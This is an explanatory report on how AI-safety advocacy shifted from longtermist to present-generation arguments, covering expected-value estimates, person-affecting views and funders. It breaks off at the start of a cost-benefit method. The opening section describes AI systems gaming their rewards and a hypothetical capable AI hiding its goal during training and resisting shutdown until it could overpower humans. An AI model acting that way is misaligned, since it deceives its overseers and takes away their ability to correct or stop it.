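# The shift from longtermist to present-generation arguments in AI safety advocacy and funding

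## What are the longtermist and present-generation cases for AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, including human extinction. Many of its early advocates and funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Longtermism, the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority, developed largely within that movement. For years, longtermists cited the enormous number of people who might one day live as a main reason to work on AI safety. From 2022 on, more advocates argued instead that advanced AI could kill or harm people who are already alive. Present-generation arguments appeal only to what could happen to people alive today and their children.

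### What both cases assume about AI

Both cases rest on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs with a formula, called the reward function, and adjusting the system so that its scores rise. Writing human intentions into such a formula has proved very hard. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list several failures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. One system paused Tetris forever, so it never lost. Researchers trained another to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage, and when they moved the coin, the system still headed right. In such cases, developers can shut the system down or change its reward. A far more capable system could learn that being shut down would keep it from its goal. It would then have reason to perform well in training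 and conceal the goal until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the premises behind this worry in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. In the not-too-distant future, people could build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. Unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Häggström supports the claim about goals with two theses: almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, and a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it reach that goal. He concedes that nobody has strictly proved the claim.

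None of these premises is about future generations. Someone who rejects them will find neither case for AI safety convincing. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, for example, rejects them when she calls existential risk from AI a "ghost story".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. Usage varies. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, and Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that the term "existential catastrophe" has no uniform definition. A global catastrophe can be much more likely than an existential one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years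 at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. If only living people count, a war that kills 5 billion and leaves survivors to rebuild is more than half as bad as extinction, but longtermists consider it a far smaller loss than extinction because the survivors would have descendants.

### The longtermist case

William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, summarized two versions of it in a reply to Scott Alexander's post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Longtermism treats protecting future people's interests as "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism treats it as *the* key moral priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it. He also thinks this choice makes little practical difference, since at present strong longtermism recommends the same actions most of the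 time.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today, where the far future starts a surprisingly long time from now, say 100 years. Calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually look ahead decades or perhaps a century. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts these with longtermism, which holds that effects thousands or even millions of years from now may matter to what people should do today.

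The longtermist argument combines an estimate of the number of future lives with a moral claim. If humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, those ten million centuries would contain 10<sup>17</sup> lives. A 0.1% chance of surviving that long therefore gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or 100 trillion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives this figure as a minimum on those assumptions. The moral claim, made by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

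Greaves and MacAskill accept the objection that the effects of some decisions fade, or become impossible to foresee, long before the year 3000. Extinction is their clearest exception, because humanity has almost no chance of evolving a second time, so preventing it changes everything afterwards. AI creates another exception that doesn't involve extinction. They describe an authoritarian leader who gets superintelligent AI first, uses an AI police force and army to suppress all opposition, and then hands power to an AI that shares his goals. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation does. Averting it would be a trajectory change, which is a lasting improvement or worsening of the long-run future by some means other than preventing extinction.

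### The present-generation case

Alexander wanted to skip the philosophy when speaking to non-philosophers. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wrote that, on those dates, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know" if you are under about 50. He thought that starting with the moral worth of descendants in the year 30,000 was inefficient and drew objections to the wrong premise. He wanted people to argue about whether there really is a high chance that everyone will die soon.

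Shulman and Thornley give two reasons to prevent an AI disaster. It could kill billions of people, and it could cause extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, which would prevent an enormous number of potential people from living happy lives. They use a cost-benefit analysis to argue that the deaths alone justify much more government action than now takes place, even if future generations do not matter. They think the longtermist argument is a poor guide for democratic governments. Many people deny that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and a government that accepted this view of the loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living citizens for tiny reductions in risk. A longtermist can reply that ethics limits the sacrifices a state may demand, whoever benefits, but this does not settle how much the state should spend.

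### One chance in a million

About 8 billion people are alive, so an action that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, for example from 10% to 9.9999%, would save 8,000 lives in expectation. This is an average, since the action would almost certainly make no difference but would have a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone. Alexander did the same calculation with a population of 7 billion and got 7,000.

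The longtermist case also counts future people, and Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of how many there will be. The lowest, 10<sup>14</sup>, corresponds to a humanity that stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a mammalian species, with ten billion lives in each century. The other two give some weight to space settlement or to digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally.

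| Whose lives count | How many | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people, lowest estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 million |
| Future people, middle estimate | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 trillion |
| Future people, main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |

Even on the lowest estimate, future lives outnumber present ones by 12,500 to 1, so a longtermist who left out the 8,000 present lives would reach practically the same answer. An action with one 12,500th of the effect on extinction risk would still save 8,000 future lives in expectation, but less than one person now alive. Greaves and MacAskill include the lowest estimate for readers who distrust the higher ones, which depend on small probabilities of very large populations.

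The size of the gap affects what must be true about AI for each case to hold. Greaves and MacAskill assume only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and still find AI safety work far better than malaria nets. Someone who counts only living people needs a higher probability of catastrophe, a nearer date or a cheap remedy. A commenter under Alexander's post gave this as a reason to keep the longtermist framing. The commenter argued that a one-in-a-thousand risk over 30 years would still make AI extremely important to a longtermist, but that its importance is much less clear on a short-term view with ordinary discounting.

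Many published estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI are well above one in a thousand. Ord puts it at 10% over the next century, which Shulman and Thornley trace to a 50% chance of human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) by 2120, multiplied by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use. If these estimates are far too high, the present-generation case cannot rest instead on the vast number of people who might live in the future.

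### Do people who are never born count?

In the lower rows of the table, a life that never begins counts as a loss comparable to a death. Many people do not accept this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so failing to create happy people is no loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Derek Parfit described the underlying intuition as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson's version is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The main rival is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing overall, whoever enjoys it.

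Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the disagreement with a choice between two donations of $4,500. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child who then lives 70 more good years. A donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). If survival means 10<sup>17</sup> future lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. On the total view, the second donation is better. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that the child already exists, while almost none of the future people need ever exist.

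Thornley himself rejects person-affecting views. A known difficulty for them is Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources, leaving people two centuries later much worse off. Conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those particular people would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the depletion is bad for none of them, yet it seems plainly wrong.

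A person-affecting view is also broader than a present-generation framing's concern for living people. Of the main types that Thornley distinguishes, only presentism excludes everyone who does not yet exist. Another type, necessitarianism, gives full weight to people who will be born whatever we do. Many person-affecting views also give full weight to preventing future lives of misery. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer defends a person-affecting view and still accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. He denies only that the happiness of possible future people contributes to that pressure.

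### Motive, stated reason and action

Someone who works on AI safety has a motive, gives an audience a reason, and recommends an action. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to make cost-benefit analysis their goal in politics. They think a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. Advocates would still be motivated by longtermism, but the reason they gave would be the benefit to people alive today. Most of the recommended actions would be the same under either policy. An exception is refuges to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, which do little for the present generation. Under this plan, governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

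Alexander thought that philosophers with longtermist motives should say so, but he preferred to talk to everyone else about existential risk. MacAskill was uneasy about promoting a means in place of the goal behind it, because people attracted by a different reason may later act differently. He warned that people told to eat less meat for their health may swap beef for chicken. Similarly, people who join AI safety out of concern for themselves may notice how much aligned AI could do for them, judge the risk of misalignment small by comparison, and start pushing for faster development.

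Many people have no longtermist motive to conceal. Another commenter under the post doubted that anyone who accepted the arguments about AI risk would ignore it because they weren't interested in future people, and wanted the field to welcome those who reject longtermism. A new sentence on an organisation's website is therefore evidence of its stated reason, while grants and research agendas are evidence of what it does. Motive is usually harder to observe than either.

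### Two meanings of "near-term"

In debates about AI, "near-term" often refers to harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about hiring or credit. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a stereotype of two rival camps, one concerned with these harms and the other with "long term" harm from misaligned AI. They think both labels are inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI may do serious damage within a decade. Häggström would drop the labels altogether. He notes that timelines (forecasts of when transformative AI or AGI will arrive) still tended to run to decades in 2021, but many had fallen to single-digit years by 2024.

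Other writers use "near-term" for a catastrophe that may come within decades, soon enough to kill people alive today. Alexander's pitch is about this danger, which someone can take seriously without having thought about harms from hiring software. In the rest of this report, "near-term" has only this meaning, and "current harms" are those already under way.

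## How did the far future become a reason for AI safety work?

Fear of dangerous machines is older than the argument that AI safety matters because of how many people could live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill trace the idea that advanced AI could be a turning point in history to two computer pioneers, Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1966. The claim that extinction is so bad because it would prevent all future people from living came from moral philosophy. Between 2003 and 2022, philosophers combined the two ideas in a series of papers and books, and several funders made the long-term future their mission.

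### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early version of the far-future argument. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost until humanity settles the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. One star could therefore run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each simulated life lasts a century, 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives are lost for every century of delay, or about 10<sup>29</sup> a second.

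Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argued from these numbers that reducing extinction risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although they seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now could plausibly hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the value that extinction would lose. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth as much in expectation as avoiding a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom put the equivalent delay at more than ten million years. He concluded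 that a utilitarian can replace the goal of maximising total welfare with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion requires that value adds up across people, at least in large part, and that goods in the distant future keep most of their worth, but it doesn't require strict utilitarianism.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" names no particular danger. To turn it into an argument for AI safety, advocates had to add that AI is a likely cause of existential catastrophe and that work done now could make such a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom used the title phrase to mean the loss from delayed technological development, but writers who cite it in support of longtermism usually mean the loss from extinction, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

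Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. On this view, the main loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He judged this comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". But some people already alive might benefit from space settlement if medicine could stop ageing, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Those people would have an enormous stake in humanity's survival, but also a reason to hurry, because more of them would die of old age with each year of delay. Bostrom therefore already thought in 2003 that the right balance between speed and safety could depend on whose lives count.

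### From one paper to a school of thought

Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers University, reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that the most important thing is to do what is best for the path our descendants will follow over millions of years or longer. On this account, a future in which humanity survives but develops badly is also a loss, so the argument covers trajectory changes as well as extinction.

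In an outline of his dissertation, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead derived the priority of existential risk from assumptions about how to add up benefits across people and weight them by their probability. He wrote that if these assumptions were relaxed very far, the far future would matter much less, and causes such as health in developing countries would become more pressing.

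In the same year, Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill cite the paper for the claim that even an extremely small cut in extinction risk has very high expected value.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the argument to general readers. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at 1 in 10, and the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in that time at about 1 in 150 million. By these estimates, AI is a far greater danger than asteroids, whether one counts only people alive today or future generations too. Ord argued that an existential catastrophe would be bad both because it would harm people alive at the time and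 because it would destroy humanity's future.

Greaves and MacAskill then compared the far-future benefits of several ways to spend money with the near-term benefits of malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. For AI, they supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce their estimated 0.1% chance of catastrophe by at least a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. The table shows the expected benefit per $100 spent, in lives or the equivalent, for each of their three estimates of the future population.

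| Use of $100 | If 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest population estimate, AI is the only one of these three risks on which new spending is more cost-effective than malaria nets, by a factor of 4,000. For someone who distrusts very large population figures, the case for strong longtermism therefore rests heavily on AI. Greaves and MacAskill concede that "no hard quantitative evidence" supports cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety, whereas the asteroid figures come from decades of sky surveys.

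MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* appeared in August 2022 and defended the weaker form of longtermism. In his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he wrote that AI takeover was only a small part of the book, and that he, like most people working on existential risk, attributed the large majority of that risk to AI. A reader could learn about longtermism from the book without seeing how much of its practical importance MacAskill thought came from AI.

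### How funders adopted the argument

Beckstead's career shows one way the argument reached funders. In July 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, published an interview with him about his dissertation (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*). By then he was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to his EA Forum biography, he next oversaw much of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them.

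Effective altruists also presented the long-term future to newcomers as a cause in its own right, and the movement had a fund named after it, the Long-Term Future Fund. *The Long-Term Future*, a profile on the movement's website, argues that humanity's descendants could live for billions or trillions of years, that people can probably affect how those lives go, and that few are trying. It recommends the cause especially to readers who expect serious existential threats within a century and can tolerate uncertainty about their own impact.

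The largest new funder to adopt this mission was the FTX Future Fund, funded mostly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was on the team. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) gives its purpose as supporting ambitious projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". The team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could spend up to $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, biological risks, economic growth and relations between great powers. When a reader asked why growth was on the list, the team answered that the work it had in mind was good from a longtermist point of view, but that it had a more robust interest in neglected existential risks such as AI.

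People seeking AI safety money from the fund were therefore applying to an organisation whose stated aim was to improve the long-term future. They didn't necessarily share that aim, since preventing an AI catastrophe would also benefit people alive today. The fund received about 1,700 applications in its first open round. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it gave away around $100 million between its launch in February 2022 and its closure that November, when FTX collapsed.

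In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (April 2022), Alexander cited MacAskill's forthcoming book and the names and slogans of the two funds as signs that longtermism was becoming a larger part of the movement's "branding". He called AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend, a central example of a "supposedly long-termist cause".

### Advocates who did not rely on the far future

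Warnings of human extinction predate longtermism. The New York Review of Books recounts that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto a decade after the first atomic bomb, warning that nuclear weapons could soon bring "universal death".

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007) reviewed his calculations in *The Big One*. Posner valued the loss from human extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion, counting six billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future lives. In Bostrom's argument, however, future lives outnumber present ones by many trillions to one.

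Posner then divided the world's yearly spending on asteroid defence, about $4 million, by the size of the loss to find the yearly probability of a strike at which that spending would be roughly right. For extinction, this probability was close to scientists' estimates. For a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, it was 1 in 800 million, while the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the world should spend more, and he counted no future lives in that calculation.

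Posner valued each life at $2 million in a strike that would kill a quarter of humanity but at only $50,000 in a rarer one that would kill everyone, so his method made the smaller strike five times as costly as extinction. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the lower value persuasive. At $2 million per life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, which strengthens the case for spending.

MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes Posner's warning that robots with more than human intelligence might arrive within decades and "turn on their creators". MIRI thought he had reached this view independently of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, because he seemed to know of only one earlier author on the subject. He expected machines to become self-aware and refuse orders, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried more that machines would pursue resources. But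 Posner left AI out of the four risks he analysed in detail. Parson explains that he did so because super-intelligent machines would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Posner is therefore a clear precedent for arguing about catastrophe without longtermism, but a much weaker one for prioritising AI on those grounds.

Later advocates focused on nearer dates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of blog posts in 2021 that this could be the most important century in human history. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. The series also describes digital people and the settlement of the galaxy, so the far future adds greatly to the stakes, but the urgency comes from the forecast that transformative AI could arrive within his readers' lifetimes.

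Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the language of the long term. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed directions for technical research on existential risks from AI over the next century. Critch later explained that he put "existential" in the title, instead of the vaguer "AI safety", because he did not think the danger was distant or that researchers could postpone dealing with it. By then he had spent about five years urging colleagues to say "AI x-risk" instead of "long-term AI risk". He used the term more narrowly than Bostrom, to mean only human extinction, according to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). Critch and Krueger wrote for researchers who were already concerned about existential safety, and did not claim that it should override other ethical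 priorities. They also cared about the long term, and their abstract refers to humanity's long-term prospects.

Some writers within effective altruism made similar points on the EA Forum, including Gregory Lewis in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) and David Kristoffersson in *The ‘far future’ is not just the far future* (2020). Present-generation arguments for AI safety were therefore circulating alongside the longtermist ones well before 2022.

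### Why a distant danger needed future people

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction 150 years from now. Practically nobody alive today would die in that catastrophe, so an argument that counts only present people's lives gives almost no reason to prevent it. But if ten billion people are alive at the time, the risk amounts to 100 million expected deaths. Someone who cares about the next few generations therefore has a strong reason to act, even without counting Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> lives.

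Low probabilities have a similar effect. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe over a century, which $1 billion would lower by 0.001 percentage points. Among 8 billion living people, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Each costs $12,500, about three times as much as saving a life with malaria nets. This understates the cost, because many people now alive would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Counting 10<sup>14</sup> future lives lowers the cost to $1 a life and makes a catastrophe in 2100 almost as great a loss as one in 2030.

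With the other assumptions unchanged, AI safety would match the nets on present lives alone if the probability of a catastrophe in the near future were only about 0.3%. Anyone who accepted Karnofsky's dates and Ord's 10% could therefore prioritize AI safety without counting future people.

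## Does the case hold if only people alive today count?

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (February 2022), Neel Nanda argued that people don't need to care about future generations to make AI safety their life's work. ("EA" is effective altruism and "x-risk" is existential risk.) He thought it was enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime. Nanda, who worked on AI safety himself, doubted the total view, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gave living people significantly more weight than people in the distant future. He thought these disagreements with longtermists made practically no difference to what he should do.

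Nanda's case for the 1% starts from the human brain, which evolved even though brains use a lot of energy and babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal. Engineers face neither limit, so they could plausibly build something more intelligent. Gorillas survive mostly because people allow it, and humans might come to depend on AI in the same way. Nanda worried most about systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain power over humans. He noted that AI research was less than 70 years old and that a paradigm takes 10 to 30 years to run its course, so even if current methods failed, another approach could reach human level in his lifetime. He estimated the risk at 10–20%, but thought the argument needed only 1%.

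Scott Alexander made a similar case that April in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, writing that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years would rarely disagree in practice. To find a case where they would, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting 1 billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future people, but a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander pointed out that real donors almost never get the chance to lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

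A 1% chance of extinction is a large problem, but Nanda gave no figure for how much of that risk a donation or a career would remove.

### The price of saving a present life

Someone who counts only living people can compare AI safety with a health charity by working out what each pays to save a life:

cost per present life saved = money spent ÷ (reduction in risk × people alive)

A good health charity saves a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion saves about 200,000 people. For $1 billion of AI safety work to save the same expected number of people alive today, it must lower the chance of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0025 percentage points (1 in 40,000).

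The formula includes only the reduction in risk, but the same reduction is more plausible when the risk is larger. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the $1 billion has to remove 1/4,000 of it. At Nanda's 1%, it has to remove 1/400, and at 0.1%, 1/40.

Alexander estimated that good charities could save 7,000 lives, the number in his one-in-a-million example, for about $30 million. An AI safety project that needed $30 million to achieve such a small reduction would therefore only match them. He doubted that this would matter in practice, because nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and $30 million could probably achieve much more.

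Eli Lifland, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (August 2022), thought this was far from obvious. At Alexander's rate, $3 billion would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Another effective altruist had proposed a fund that aimed to achieve the same reduction for $100 million to $1 billion. Alexander's figure was only three times the top of that range, well within the margin of error. Lifland also thought small probabilities were unavoidable, since a single day's work by an average safety researcher must change the risk by much less than one in a million.

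### Lifland's estimates

Lifland found it suspicious that people who care about all future generations and people who care about none would recommend the same work. To test this, he estimated the cost of saving a life through several causes, counting only people alive today.

| Cause | Rough cost per human life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
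| Preventing extinction from pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

Lifland's AI figure comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, which had estimated some years earlier that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending and a total risk of 10%, so a 1% cut meant 0.1 percentage points. This would save 8 million lives for $3 billion, or $375 per life.

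The pandemic figure involves more guesswork. A published estimate implied a cost of $104,167 per life, but its authors thought it conservative. Lifland chose a number about a hundred times lower, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

On these figures, AI safety saves 12 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets. Lifland nevertheless called the causes roughly equal, because he thought such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was unconvinced that an advantage of 4 to 20 times counted against the present-generation case. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, agreed with Moskovitz on the assumption that Lifland's numbers were right. But he thought the projects available to AI funders reduced the risk by substantially less than 80,000 Hours had estimated.

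### $9,000 or $325?

The disagreement came up again after *Essays on Longtermism* appeared in 2025. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a forum post about the collection, claimed that people can regard existential risk as a top priority without being longtermists. Thornley disagreed in the comments. The more optimistic calculations in his paper with Shulman implied that reducing existential risk saves the life of one person alive today for about $9,000. The same money spent on malaria prevention would save about two people, and a shrimp welfare charity could use it to reduce the suffering of 12.6 million farmed shrimp.

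Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong. If AI safety needed a project the size of the Manhattan Project, costing $26 billion in today's money, to reduce existential risk by "a mere 1%", saving a present life would cost $325. This figure treats the 1% as a full percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. If the project removed 1% of a 10% risk, each life saved would cost $3,250.

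The next table compares these assumptions and those of Greaves and MacAskill. Every row is based on a population of 8 billion and a catastrophe that kills everyone, so some results differ slightly from the published ones.

| Assumption | Spending | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Cut per $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | $12,500 |
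| Shulman and Thornley, optimistic case | $400 billion | 0.5 | 0.00125 | $10,000 |
| Match a $5,000 health charity | $1 billion | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | $5,000 |
| Alexander's break-even case | $30 million | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | $3,750 |
| Lifland | $3 billion | 0.1 | 0.033 | $375 |
| Manhattan Project comment | $26 billion | 1 | 0.038 | $325 |

The highest price is 38 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from how much risk each writer expects $1 billion to remove, which nobody has measured. Thornley conceded that any such calculation "has to be a little vibes-based", since there is little evidence about how far a given intervention would reduce the risk. The effective altruist who proposed the fund, who posts as Linch, said he did much of his thinking about its numbers in a single clear-headed afternoon and adjusted them somewhat over the next few days. By comparison, GiveWell, which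 evaluates health charities, has worked on its estimates for years.

A commenter from 80,000 Hours told Lifland that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that funders would spend tens of billions over the next few decades. The commenter guessed that extra donations at that level would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. That would raise Lifland's $375 to between $3,750, which is slightly better than malaria nets, and $37,500, which is much worse. Lifland wasn't sure that the easiest work came first in AI safety, because researchers hadn't yet settled on basic methods.

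Another commenter noted that multiplying a whole century's risk by 8 billion overstates what living people stand to lose, because they will age and die in the meantime. This correction matters less if the danger comes soon. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people already alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the years of life saved in the United States by preventing a catastrophe in 2035.

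Several commenters thought Lifland had set the value of chicken welfare far too low, and one estimated that work against factory farming is 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk if future people don't count. But farmed chickens live for 40 days to two years, so campaigns for better housing mostly help birds that haven't hatched when the donor gives. A strict rule of counting only those already alive would exclude nearly all of these birds, along with future people.

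### Can a government use the longtermist argument?

Shulman and Thornley ask instead how much a democratic government should spend. They say the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots" because of the sacrifices living citizens would have to make.

Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists not to argue for government money by combining estimates of future populations with official values for a life. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules. If a government applied the $7 million figure to 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 future lives in expectation. Without discounting, the government should be willing to pay $700 billion for that reduction. Counting only people now alive, the same reduction would save eight lives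 in expectation, worth $56 million.

They also describe what a government might do if it took the argument seriously. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a small chance of causing extinction. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the world, where residents would train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. A government that tried this would lose most citizens' support.

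Toby Ord disagreed in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without multiplying by the number of future lives. For example, a person might feel bound to the 10,000 generations who came before and not want to belong to the one that breaks the chain. Ord also denied that valuing people equally across time requires vast sacrifices. Most people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, but still accept limits on what a state may take from some people to benefit others. The world spent less than a thousandth of 1% of its output on existential risks, and Ord wanted at least a hundredfold increase, with 1% of output as a possible longer-term target.

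Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't demand too much, but worried that they give a finance ministry no way to decide which projects to fund. A ministry needs to know how much risk $1 billion must remove before a project is worth the money, and neither the unbroken chain nor a general limit on sacrifice provides that figure. Ord's reply therefore defends longtermism against the charge of extremism, but officials would still need some other method to set a budget.

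### The cost-benefit calculation

Shulman and Thornley recommend the method that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Agencies often infer this from wages, since employers have to pay more for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

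The calculation has five steps:

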